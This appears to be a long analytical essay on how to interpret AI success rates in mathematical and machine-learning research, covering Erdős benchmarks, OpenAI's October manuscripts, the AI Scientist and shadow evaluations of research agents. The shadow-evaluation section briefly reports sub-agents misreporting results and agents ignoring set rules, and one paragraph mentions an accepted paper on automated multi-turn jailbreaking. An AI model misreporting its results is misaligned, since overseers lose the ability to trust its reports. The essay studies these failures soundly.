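If a system has an independent 1% chance of solving each problem, its chance of solving at least one is 63% for 100 problems and over 99% for 500. A company with a weak system can therefore be nearly certain of having a success to announce if it tries enough problems.

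Even a long list of successes is weak evidence of a repeatable ability if the number of attempts is unknown. Ten solved problems could come from ten attempts, or from a thousand attempts at a success rate of 1%. OpenAI called its ten August results "a selection" of what its model had found. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes such results as an existence proof and argues that a fixed set of problems can supply the missing "denominator", the number of problems attempted.

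Aletheia's 13 correct answers on 700 Erdős problems also don't establish a 1.9% success rate on open research problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that some of the answers came from the literature and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Some weren't research problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Erdős problem 397, one of the early AI successes, was the same as a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

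### Two of 68 Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős is the cleanest test so far of how often AI solves hard, significant problems. Thomas Bloom chose his favourites from the 652 problems still open on his website, picking ones he thought both significant and difficult. A system gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). It has a library of papers but no internet access, and must prove or disprove each statement in Lean.

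Epoch AI ran five models on the 68 entries. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2, taking 15 or 16 hours on each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

Two of 68 is 2.9%, but with so few successes luck matters a great deal. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate p at which Astra would have had only a 2.5% chance of solving two or more:

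1 − (1 − p)⁶⁸ − 68p(1 − p)⁶⁷ = 0.025.

Its upper end is the rate at which Astra would have had only a 2.5% chance of solving two or fewer:

(1 − p)⁶⁸ + 68p(1 − p)⁶⁷ + 2,278p²(1 − p)⁶⁶ = 0.025,

where 2,278 is the number of ways to choose two problems from 68. The solutions are about 0.4% and 10.2%. At the upper rate, Astra would solve about seven such problems on average and had an unlucky run. At the lower rate, it would need about four benchmarks of this size to solve one problem on average.

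The interval is also too wide to conclude from Astra's score alone that it is better than the other four models, because a score of zero out of 68 is compatible with any success rate up to about 5%.

The 68 entries aren't all separate problems, either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains that three of them come from one question, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. It asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has an entry for each. Counting the 65 underlying problems instead raises the upper end of the interval only to 10.7%.

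A bigger limitation is that this calculation treats the problems as a random sample, but Bloom chose them by hand. The interval is therefore some evidence about other problems he would rate equally highly, but very little about mathematics in general. He also chose only problems that were still open in August 2026. He roughly estimates that AI had already solved three to five of similar quality, and leaving those out makes the list harder than it would have been a year earlier.

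The Lean requirement makes the test even harder. The unit-distance proof was 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that a full formalisation took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might find the idea for one of the 68 problems but run out of money before formalising it.

### What happens on repeated attempts

Epoch AI also ran Astra on the same problems repeatedly, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These runs don't count towards the benchmark score, but they give a better idea of what a 3% success rate means.

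| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| Other problems attempted | 0 of 172 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had that chance of success, the probability of six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been about one in seven million. Evidently a few problems were well within Astra's ability and most were far beyond it.

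The success rate therefore mostly reflects how many problems on the list the model can solve, and is a poor guide to its chance on a particular problem. Astra should solve roughly three of a hundred new problems of this kind, but may fail every time in a hundred attempts at the same difficult one. It does show a repeatable ability on Problems 74 and 126, in the narrow sense that it solves them whenever anyone asks. It also seems clearly better at them than the other four models, which failed at both, though they had only one attempt each.

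### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind ran a similar test earlier in the year with AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which AI agents write proofs in Lean and use the error messages to correct them. DeepMind released the paper in May 2026, with Aarhus University mathematician Gergely Bérczi as a co-author. According to the university, the system worked autonomously for hours or days and solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems that already had Lean statements, but Bérczi helped identify suitable problems, validated the solutions and co-wrote versions of the proofs in ordinary language.

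AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 problems, or 2.5% (95% interval 1.2% to 4.8%). Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns, or 9% (95% interval 7% to 12%). The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The conjectures were probably easier than the first set of problems.

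AlphaProof Nexus and Astra have almost the same success rate on Erdős problems, but they were tested on different lists. Bloom deliberately chose hard problems for his list, while DeepMind's was much larger and wasn't filtered for difficulty. This matters because many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved fairly easy once someone tried them. Solving 3% of Bloom's list is therefore probably the greater achievement.

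### First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) uses problems closer to daily research. The organisers had solved ten questions that came up in their own work, and the answers had never been on the internet. They published the questions in February, with the answers encrypted, and released the solutions a week later.

That first batch was an informal experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers set no rules for how people should use AI and didn't grade the attempts. The counts of six solutions for Aletheia and five for OpenAI therefore depend on the judgement of experts consulted by people other than the organisers.

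OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes in general terms the human guidance behind its score. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI first thought a sixth proof was correct but later agreed it was wrong.

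The model was still in training at the time. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued. The score of five therefore combines results from several versions of the model and involves human selection, so it isn't the success rate of any one system working alone.

The second batch, in June, was a proper benchmark, in which the organisers themselves tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams had built around publicly available models. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. The paper used their reports to test automatic checking, but had to leave out one of the four systems because each of that system's proofs contained so many errors.

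According to the summary in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the AI's solutions to at least seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. In three cases the AI's argument differed from the known solution. Several solutions left out so much credit to earlier work that they would have counted as plagiarism if a person had written them.

Seven successes on ten problems give an interval of 35% to 93% for the success rate. Even that overstates the performance of any single system, because a problem counts towards the seven if any of the four systems passed. The questions are also much smaller in scope than a typical Annals paper. OpenAI thought that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the first ten in a week, although at least a couple had been open for years.

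### A random sample of conjectures

Jenne and colleagues tested AI on ordinary open problems that were not selected for importance or promise. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the paper and a plain instruction to make a sustained attempt to prove or refute the conjecture. A stronger model then tried the unresolved conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra Pro made the last attempt. Nobody gave the models mathematical hints, though the later ones could see the earlier attempts.

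The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Jenne and colleagues had a fresh copy of the same model check each answer, and 84% passed, leaving about 105 apparent solutions, or a little over half the sample. The median cost per attempt was less than $2.

Much of this is less impressive than it sounds. No expert checked the solutions, and a model may well miss its own mistakes. Another AI review classed about 60% of the approved counterexamples from the first two passes as standard examples that a specialist would try early, and the rest as routine modifications of them. One counterexample was the trivial group, which has only one element, and another was a graph with a single point. In such cases the conjecture's author had probably forgotten to exclude the trivial case.

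The study is more useful as a warning about success rates, because models of the same generation solved 0% to 3% of Bloom's favourite problems but produced plausible answers to more than half of a random sample.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 came from a list of roughly 4,000 problems. Its 722 manuscripts fall into 372 "families". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family may contain a main result with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Counting families therefore makes more sense than counting manuscripts. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%.

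With such a large sample, the 95% interval is only about 8.4% to 10.2%, so luck is a minor concern compared with what OpenAI counted.

OpenAI says that most results came from one fixed procedure, which took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average. In the prompt, which thezvi quotes in part, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". The exceptions to this procedure included the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. People also edited the zeta paper for readability.

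Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks people should treat any claim about solving these problems with one prompt to one agent as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

It is also unclear where the 4,000 problems came from. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that OpenAI's team built new test sets of unsolved problems after its models had mastered competition questions. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected the model had proposed them itself, and OpenAI didn't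 answer when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the 9% could be too high as an estimate for problems that people choose, because a model may propose questions close to what it can already prove.

The figure may also be too low. IBTimes Australia reports that the 722 manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that the company considered too minor. Without a list of the failures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large either effect is.

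### How many of the October results will stand

The number of problems with Lean proofs gives the firmest lower estimate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean proofs at the time of release, which is about a third of the 372 and 3.2% of the 4,000.

Other reports give higher figures. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* put the number at 300. Some of the difference may be due to formalisations that OpenAI added later. Some may also depend on whether manuscripts or families were counted, since 300 is 42% of the 722 manuscripts but 81% of the 372 families.

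The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew and the 14 it revised the next day make up 2.4% of the release. Some revisions were minor, such as correcting an outdated citation, but others repaired proofs. These are only the problems found in one day of checking. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports an OpenAI representative's estimate that the company had published about half the results without full verification.

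Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, gave one of the few numerical assessments. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found seven significant. Only one of the 30 had a formal proof. If specialists found the same share of all 372 families significant, OpenAI's success rate for significant results would be about 2% rather than 9%. This calculation is very rough, since Buzzard counted manuscripts rather than families and covered only one area of mathematics, and another number theorist might have chosen more or fewer. Even seven significant papers in number theory would be remarkable, but "significant" is a lower standard than Annals level.

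Later reactions are mixed. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

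In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". His complaint was that he couldn't understand the paper, so the theorem may still be true. But judges need to understand a paper before they can say that it matches the best papers of a year.

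A formal proof doesn't always show that the accompanying paper is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files and found that the two don't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but Lean has not checked the proof in the paper. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the October manuscripts.

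OpenAI has since added to its successes, but they are no easier to count. On 26 October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a central hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. It published the first two but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, so outsiders can't yet count that result as a success.

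### Why the success rates aren't comparable

The rates in these tests run from about 3% to 70%. Most of that spread comes from the choice of problems and the standard for a correct answer.

| Test | Solved | Rate | 95% interval | Choice of problems | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 3% | 0.4–10% | Bloom, for significance and difficulty | Lean |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.2–4.8% | Open problems with Lean statements | Lean |
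| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 44 of 492 | 9% | 7–12% | Open conjectures from an online catalogue | Lean |
| First Proof, second batch, best of four systems | At least 7 of 10 | 70% | 35–93% | Mathematicians, from research they had finished | Human referees |
| Random conjectures | About 105 of 200 | 53% | 45–60% | Random draw from recent papers | A language model |
| OpenAI, October | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% | 8–10% | OpenAI | Lean for some, OpenAI for the rest |

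The intervals allow only for luck. They don't cover mistakes by the checkers or the fact that some problems are harder than others.

A model's success rate can change with the choice of problems, even if the model stays the same. If Epoch AI added 68 random conjectures from recent papers to Bloom's 68 problems and Astra solved half the new ones, its overall rate would rise from 3% to 26%, though it would be no better at mathematics. A useful comparison between two systems has to give both the same problems, budget and checker.

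A system with a low success rate can still have a repeatable ability. A system that solves just 1% of 4,000 problems at the level of Annals would produce about 40 such papers, roughly as many as the journal publishes in a year, and could probably do so again with another list of the same kind. Whether this would win the bet depends mainly on whether the cost of failed attempts counts toward the $100,000 limit.

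But experts will have to read all 4,000 answers to find the 40 good papers, unless the system detects its own failures or Lean rejects them. The share of a system's claimed solutions that are correct therefore matters as much as its success rate.

### Success on demand

No test comes close to showing that AI can solve nearly any research problem an expert would choose. A convincing test would need many problems, because a system that succeeds 74% of the time would still solve ten in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a true success rate below 90% with 95% confidence, the system would have to solve 29 in a row.

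The best mathematicians couldn't pass such a test either. They spend much of their careers on problems they never solve, and they often avoid problems outside their speciality. A fairer test of whether AI has an absolute advantage would give top mathematicians and AI the same new problems, with comparable budgets, and count how many each solved. First Proof doesn't make this comparison, because the mathematicians who contributed its questions had already solved all of them, so their success rate is 100% by design.

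### Mathematics without a statement to prove

All of these tests start with a finished question, usually a precise statement that is either true or false. First Proof chose such questions as a first step and says that tests of higher-level research tasks are also essential. Much of mathematics is working out what the statement should be. Class field theory, the body of number theory that supplied most of the unit-distance proof, took decades to build, and much of that work was finding the right concepts. That work could not have been set as a test question and marked right or wrong.

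Even a random sample of conjectures over-represents some areas of mathematics. Most of the conjectures Jenne and colleagues collected came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. Mathematicians publish fewer conjectures in differential equations, optimisation, numerical analysis and probability, although they write more papers on these subjects than on number theory or algebraic geometry. Tests that use Lean also favour subjects whose basic concepts are already in its library.

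Jenne and colleagues also found that the models' answers contained many lemmas and theorems but very few new definitions. This fits the common view that AI mostly recombines existing ideas, although a short answer to one conjecture may not need a new definition. There is also little evidence that AI chooses questions better than people. thezvi, who is very enthusiastic about the October results, wrote that "we cannot yet show" AI to be better at making conjectures.

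Litt might lose the bet even if models are weak at building theories, because he intends to lean towards Besiroglu if they can write great papers in only some parts of number theory.

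## Machine learning papers written by AI

Most machine learning papers report experiments rather than proofs. Typically, the authors propose a change to how a model learns, train the model with and without the change, and compare the two versions on data not used in training. All of this happens on computers, so an AI system can do it without a laboratory. But machine learning has no equivalent of Lean to confirm that the experiments support a paper's main claim. The authors have to decide which comparisons would be convincing, and reviewers have to judge whether they chose well.

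### How the AI Scientist makes a paper

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with researchers at several universities, is a well-documented attempt to automate the whole process. In the newer of its two versions, a person supplies a broad topic and the system does the rest. Lu and colleagues describe how it works:

1. *Ideas.* A language model proposes ideas one after another and adds them to an archive. Each has a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
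2. *Experiments.* The model writes a program to test the idea, runs it, and writes improved versions in the light of the results.
3. *Plots.* A model that can read images checks the graphs for problems such as missing labels, and sends the program back if it finds any.
4. *Manuscript.* The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and searches the literature for work to cite.
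5. *Review.* The automated reviewer grades the finished paper.

The experiments form a tree in which each node is a program and its results. The system can add a node by revising an earlier program, either to fix the bug if it crashed or to improve it if it ran. The system first gets a basic version working, then tunes settings such as the learning rate, runs the main experiments, and finally removes or changes parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best node to start the next stage from. For the papers that the developers submitted to reviewers, the limit was 57 nodes of up to an hour each.

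Always keeping the best result can make luck look like improvement. Suppose twelve variants of a method all have a true accuracy of 80%, and luck typically moves each measured score by about one percentage point. The best of the twelve will score about 81.6% on average, and reporting that score would suggest an improvement that doesn't exist. The AI Scientist partly guards against this by rerunning experiments from different random starting points and averaging the results.

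### Three papers at a workshop

Conferences such as ICLR also host workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme with a lower bar for acceptance. In 2025 the developers, with the organisers' consent, sent three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop on ideas that had not worked as hoped. The workshop reviewed 43 papers and accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

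One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which was enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as planned, because they didn't want to set a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for AI-written papers. They also reviewed all three papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

At a 70% acceptance rate, someone who submits three typical papers has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of getting at least one accepted and a 22% chance of getting at most one accepted. The result is therefore consistent with the papers being typical of the workshop or somewhat worse.

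The successful paper was about networks that learn the parts of a problem but can't recombine them in new ways. It proposed adding a penalty during training,

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows when the network's internal representation changes sharply from one symbol to the next, and λ sets how much this counts. The system tested the method on made-up arithmetic expressions and found that it didn't help and sometimes made training harder. A negative result like this suited the workshop.

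The developers then checked the code and found a serious problem that the reviewers' published comments don't mention. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing. If that is the share of test questions that also appeared in training, a network could get about 57% of them right from memory, without recombining anything. The AI-written paper also misdescribed which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one of its graphs contradicted the text. The reviewers mostly made sensible requests for better motivation and for tests on other kinds of network, but these don't address whether the experiment measured what it was supposed to.

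### Who chose the three papers

*The AI Scientist-v2* describes how the system's developers picked three ideas from about 40, ran each several times and selected the best manuscript for each idea. A later, fuller count gives 161 ideas, 30 experimental runs and 37 manuscripts. The developers also changed the system's instructions partway through to get more practical ideas.

Some of this filtering was mechanical, such as rejecting drafts with broken citations, but the developers also judged which ideas were promising and whether the experiments matched the hypothesis, which takes expertise. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have written the three papers without the filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. But if the developers had submitted all 37 manuscripts, the share accepted would presumably have been well below one in three. *The AI Scientist-v2* leaves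 measuring that rate to future work.

Software might eventually take over this selection. When the developers adjusted their automated reviewer to workshop standards, it rated only the successful paper above the threshold. But choosing one of the three papers at random would also have picked the successful one a third of the time.

### Whether newer models write better papers

Lu and colleagues also had the AI Scientist write papers with models released from 2023 to 2025. Papers by newer models scored higher, and in a linear fit, release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this trend "a clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be far more capable. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper.

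All these scores came from the automated reviewer, which may be biased towards style. Each model's average covers only three or six papers, and the workshop's reviewers saw only three papers in total, too few to check the trend against human opinion. Scaling laws in machine learning normally predict performance from the amount of computing or data, and a line through release dates is much weaker evidence. Even by the automated reviewer's scores, the papers from recent models only approached the borderline for a workshop.

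### Zochi at a main conference

In May 2025 the company Intology announced that its system Zochi had written a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings are much more selective than a workshop. The paper describes an automated method for getting a language model to violate its safety rules over several turns of conversation.

People were more involved in Zochi's paper, however. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the acceptance as Intology's own report and note that humans helped with the manuscript, internal review and the rebuttal, a reply to reviewers' criticisms that can get a borderline paper accepted. The developers of the AI Scientist, who are competitors, go further and describe Zochi's process as a collaboration in which people steered the experiments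 and made the figures. The AI Scientist therefore has the stronger claim to autonomy, although Zochi's paper was accepted at a better venue.

The acceptance also doesn't show how many other papers Intology tried. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues named only these two systems as examples of end-to-end research that had gone through blind peer review. Their list was selective, so an AI-written paper may well have been accepted at a main conference in 2026 without appearing on it.

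### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Peer review assesses only the finished paper, so it can't isolate which part of the research an AI does badly. Stanford researchers studied the ideas separately in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing to write research ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

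People took this as a sign that AI was already good at the creative part of research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked in practice in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, 19 from humans and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from.

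| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost almost two points overall and the human ideas only 0.6. The difference between these drops is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but not if each of the 43 ideas does. Treating each idea as one observation is safer, since reviews of the same project tend to be similar.

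The researchers who worked on human ideas also spent about 20% more time (113 hours compared with 94). This may explain a little of the gap, but probably not much, because reviewers gave the code in both groups the same average score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a very old model, and a current one might do better. The finding about reviewers should last longer. In most cases, the score expert reviewers gave an idea before anyone had tried it was only weakly related to its score afterwards. This is a problem for any research agent that has to choose among dozens of its own proposals before running an experiment.

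### Borrowed ideas and unsupported results

Some of the apparent novelty may also come from other people's work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and told them to look for similarities to existing papers rather than rate how novel the ideas seemed. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work, without crediting it. The researchers who wrote the original papers checked these cases. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly at catching such copying because the ideas had been reworded.

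Experts who searched human proposals equally hard would probably find some borrowing too. But the result makes the high novelty ratings of 2024 less impressive, because a reviewer who doesn't know the source of an idea will naturally think it's new. The AI Scientist's search for similar papers is meant to catch borrowed ideas, but it depends on the model recognising the same method under a different name.

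A paper can also report results that its experiments don't support. In the older version of the AI Scientist, experiments on language models often went wrong because the program leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict. The scores looked excellent, but the model was partly copying the answer. A reader who sees only the finished paper is unlikely to notice this.

More recent audits therefore compare the paper with its code. ReAgent, the tool in *Beyond the Text* (2026), finds the code that should support each of a paper's claims and runs it to check the claim. An audit like this might have caught the overlapping data in the workshop paper. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that papers by a newer research agent pass a different audit, which covers code, results and bibliography. When the developers removed three agents that check and refine the work, papers sometimes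 failed. This suggests that extra checking can prevent many of these errors, although the developers were testing their own system. Passing the audit doesn't show that a paper is worth reading, since a trivial claim can also match its code.

### The shadow evaluations

To test whole research projects without relying on the luck of peer review, Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper. They then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as if for a top conference. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

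They did this with two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- *Personas*, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It asks whether one can measure a language model's personality traits and adjust them separately by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- *Tabular models*, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto. It concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, and asks for an alarm that goes off when new data are so different from the old that the model's accuracy drops.

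The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools and lets it delegate work to copies of itself. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, further credits for renting GPUs (the chips used to train models), and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

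People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were inscrutable. None of this involved research ideas, so the work was close to autonomous in the bet's sense.

#### What the agents did well

The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the results came out, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions, and nearly all who answered this question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

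The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early attempts. The agents also produced a few minor findings that the authors found interesting. In the Personas project, for example, earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

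The agents were also fairly honest. Copies of the model misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before it reached the final draft. The agents started with attractive claims but gave them up when the evidence went against them, although most of the collaborators had expected them to cherry-pick results.

#### Why the authors rejected the papers

| | Personas | Tabular models |
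|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both authors complained about badly chosen data and dense writing. A more basic problem with the tabular paper was that the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

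Part of the explanation is in the agents' logs. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. A small test often misses a real effect. Suppose that a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of 100 examples. The difference will be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. An agent that starts with its best ideas and drops every one that fails such a test will therefore throw away most of its good ideas and be left with weaker ones.

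The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model credits unspent.

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that rated their early drafts favorably. The AI reviews listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated both kinds as about equally important.

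They also ignored simple instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The Personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15.

#### A second model

Because OpenClaw or the particular model could have caused a poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. This agent clearly improved on the earlier work by finding a dataset in which the data had really changed over time or place, rather than altering data artificially. But its experiments were also too small, it made no novel contribution, and its draft had badly formatted figures.

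It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Both agents could check their budgets at any time, so the problem was their spending decisions rather than a lack of information.

#### What two papers can rule out

Two attempts with no successes are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 84%, by the method used for the Erdős problems. A researcher whose papers get into NeurIPS half the time would have a one in four chance of having both of two submissions rejected.

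The scores and logs are more informative than that, because both papers were far below the bar and failed for similar reasons. A system that usually writes good papers would be unlikely to produce two such papers. But the results don't rule out a system that succeeds on, say, one question in five, which would be enough for a company willing to pay for many attempts.

The graders may also have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Nobody graded the human papers under the same conditions. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed, as a human researcher might.

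Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. They published the expert reviews, survey responses and logs so that others could check their work. The models tested are now a bigger limitation. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research, and newer models have appeared since. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and stronger models.

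### Engineering or judgement

AI systems seem to have become much better at engineering in a year. The AI Scientist's failures in 2025 included programs that didn't implement the idea, unreliable citations and duplicated figures. The agents of 2026 managed their own machines for days and wrote a script that could reproduce every result in the paper. Their worst mistakes were in choosing data for a convincing test, deciding when to abandon an approach, and judging how much a negative result proves.

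Agents do much better when someone else has made these decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents outperformed human experts, for example at improving the training of small language models. In each experiment, people had already chosen a metric for the agent to improve, and a program could measure it. An open research question doesn't come with such a metric, and choosing one is a large part of the work.

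The distinction isn't always clear. Using a larger test set is partly a technical matter that a rule might fix, but the agents acknowledged the team's rules about how long to explore early on and later ignored them. When the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the set-up after some trial runs, it made the same kind of mistake, making sweeping changes based on single examples. Kirgis and his co-authors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early conclusion.

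Better feedback might help. *ScientistTwo* reports that its system produces more effective ideas when AI reviewers criticise them and the system revises them, though this evidence again comes from the developers. AI reviewers also concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

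How fast this improves may depend on whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. If they can, developers could use their verdicts to train research agents, much as they use Lean to train models to write proofs, and the agents' judgement might improve quickly. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were right to reject both papers, but they might have rejected any paper. Having them review the two human papers would be an easy first test.

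## Papers in the experimental and social sciences

A mouse study or a change in the minimum wage is harder to rerun than a machine learning experiment whose code is available. So readers of a biology or economics paper have to trust that the researchers labelled their samples correctly, reported the trials that failed, and didn't pick a hypothesis after seeing which one fitted the data.

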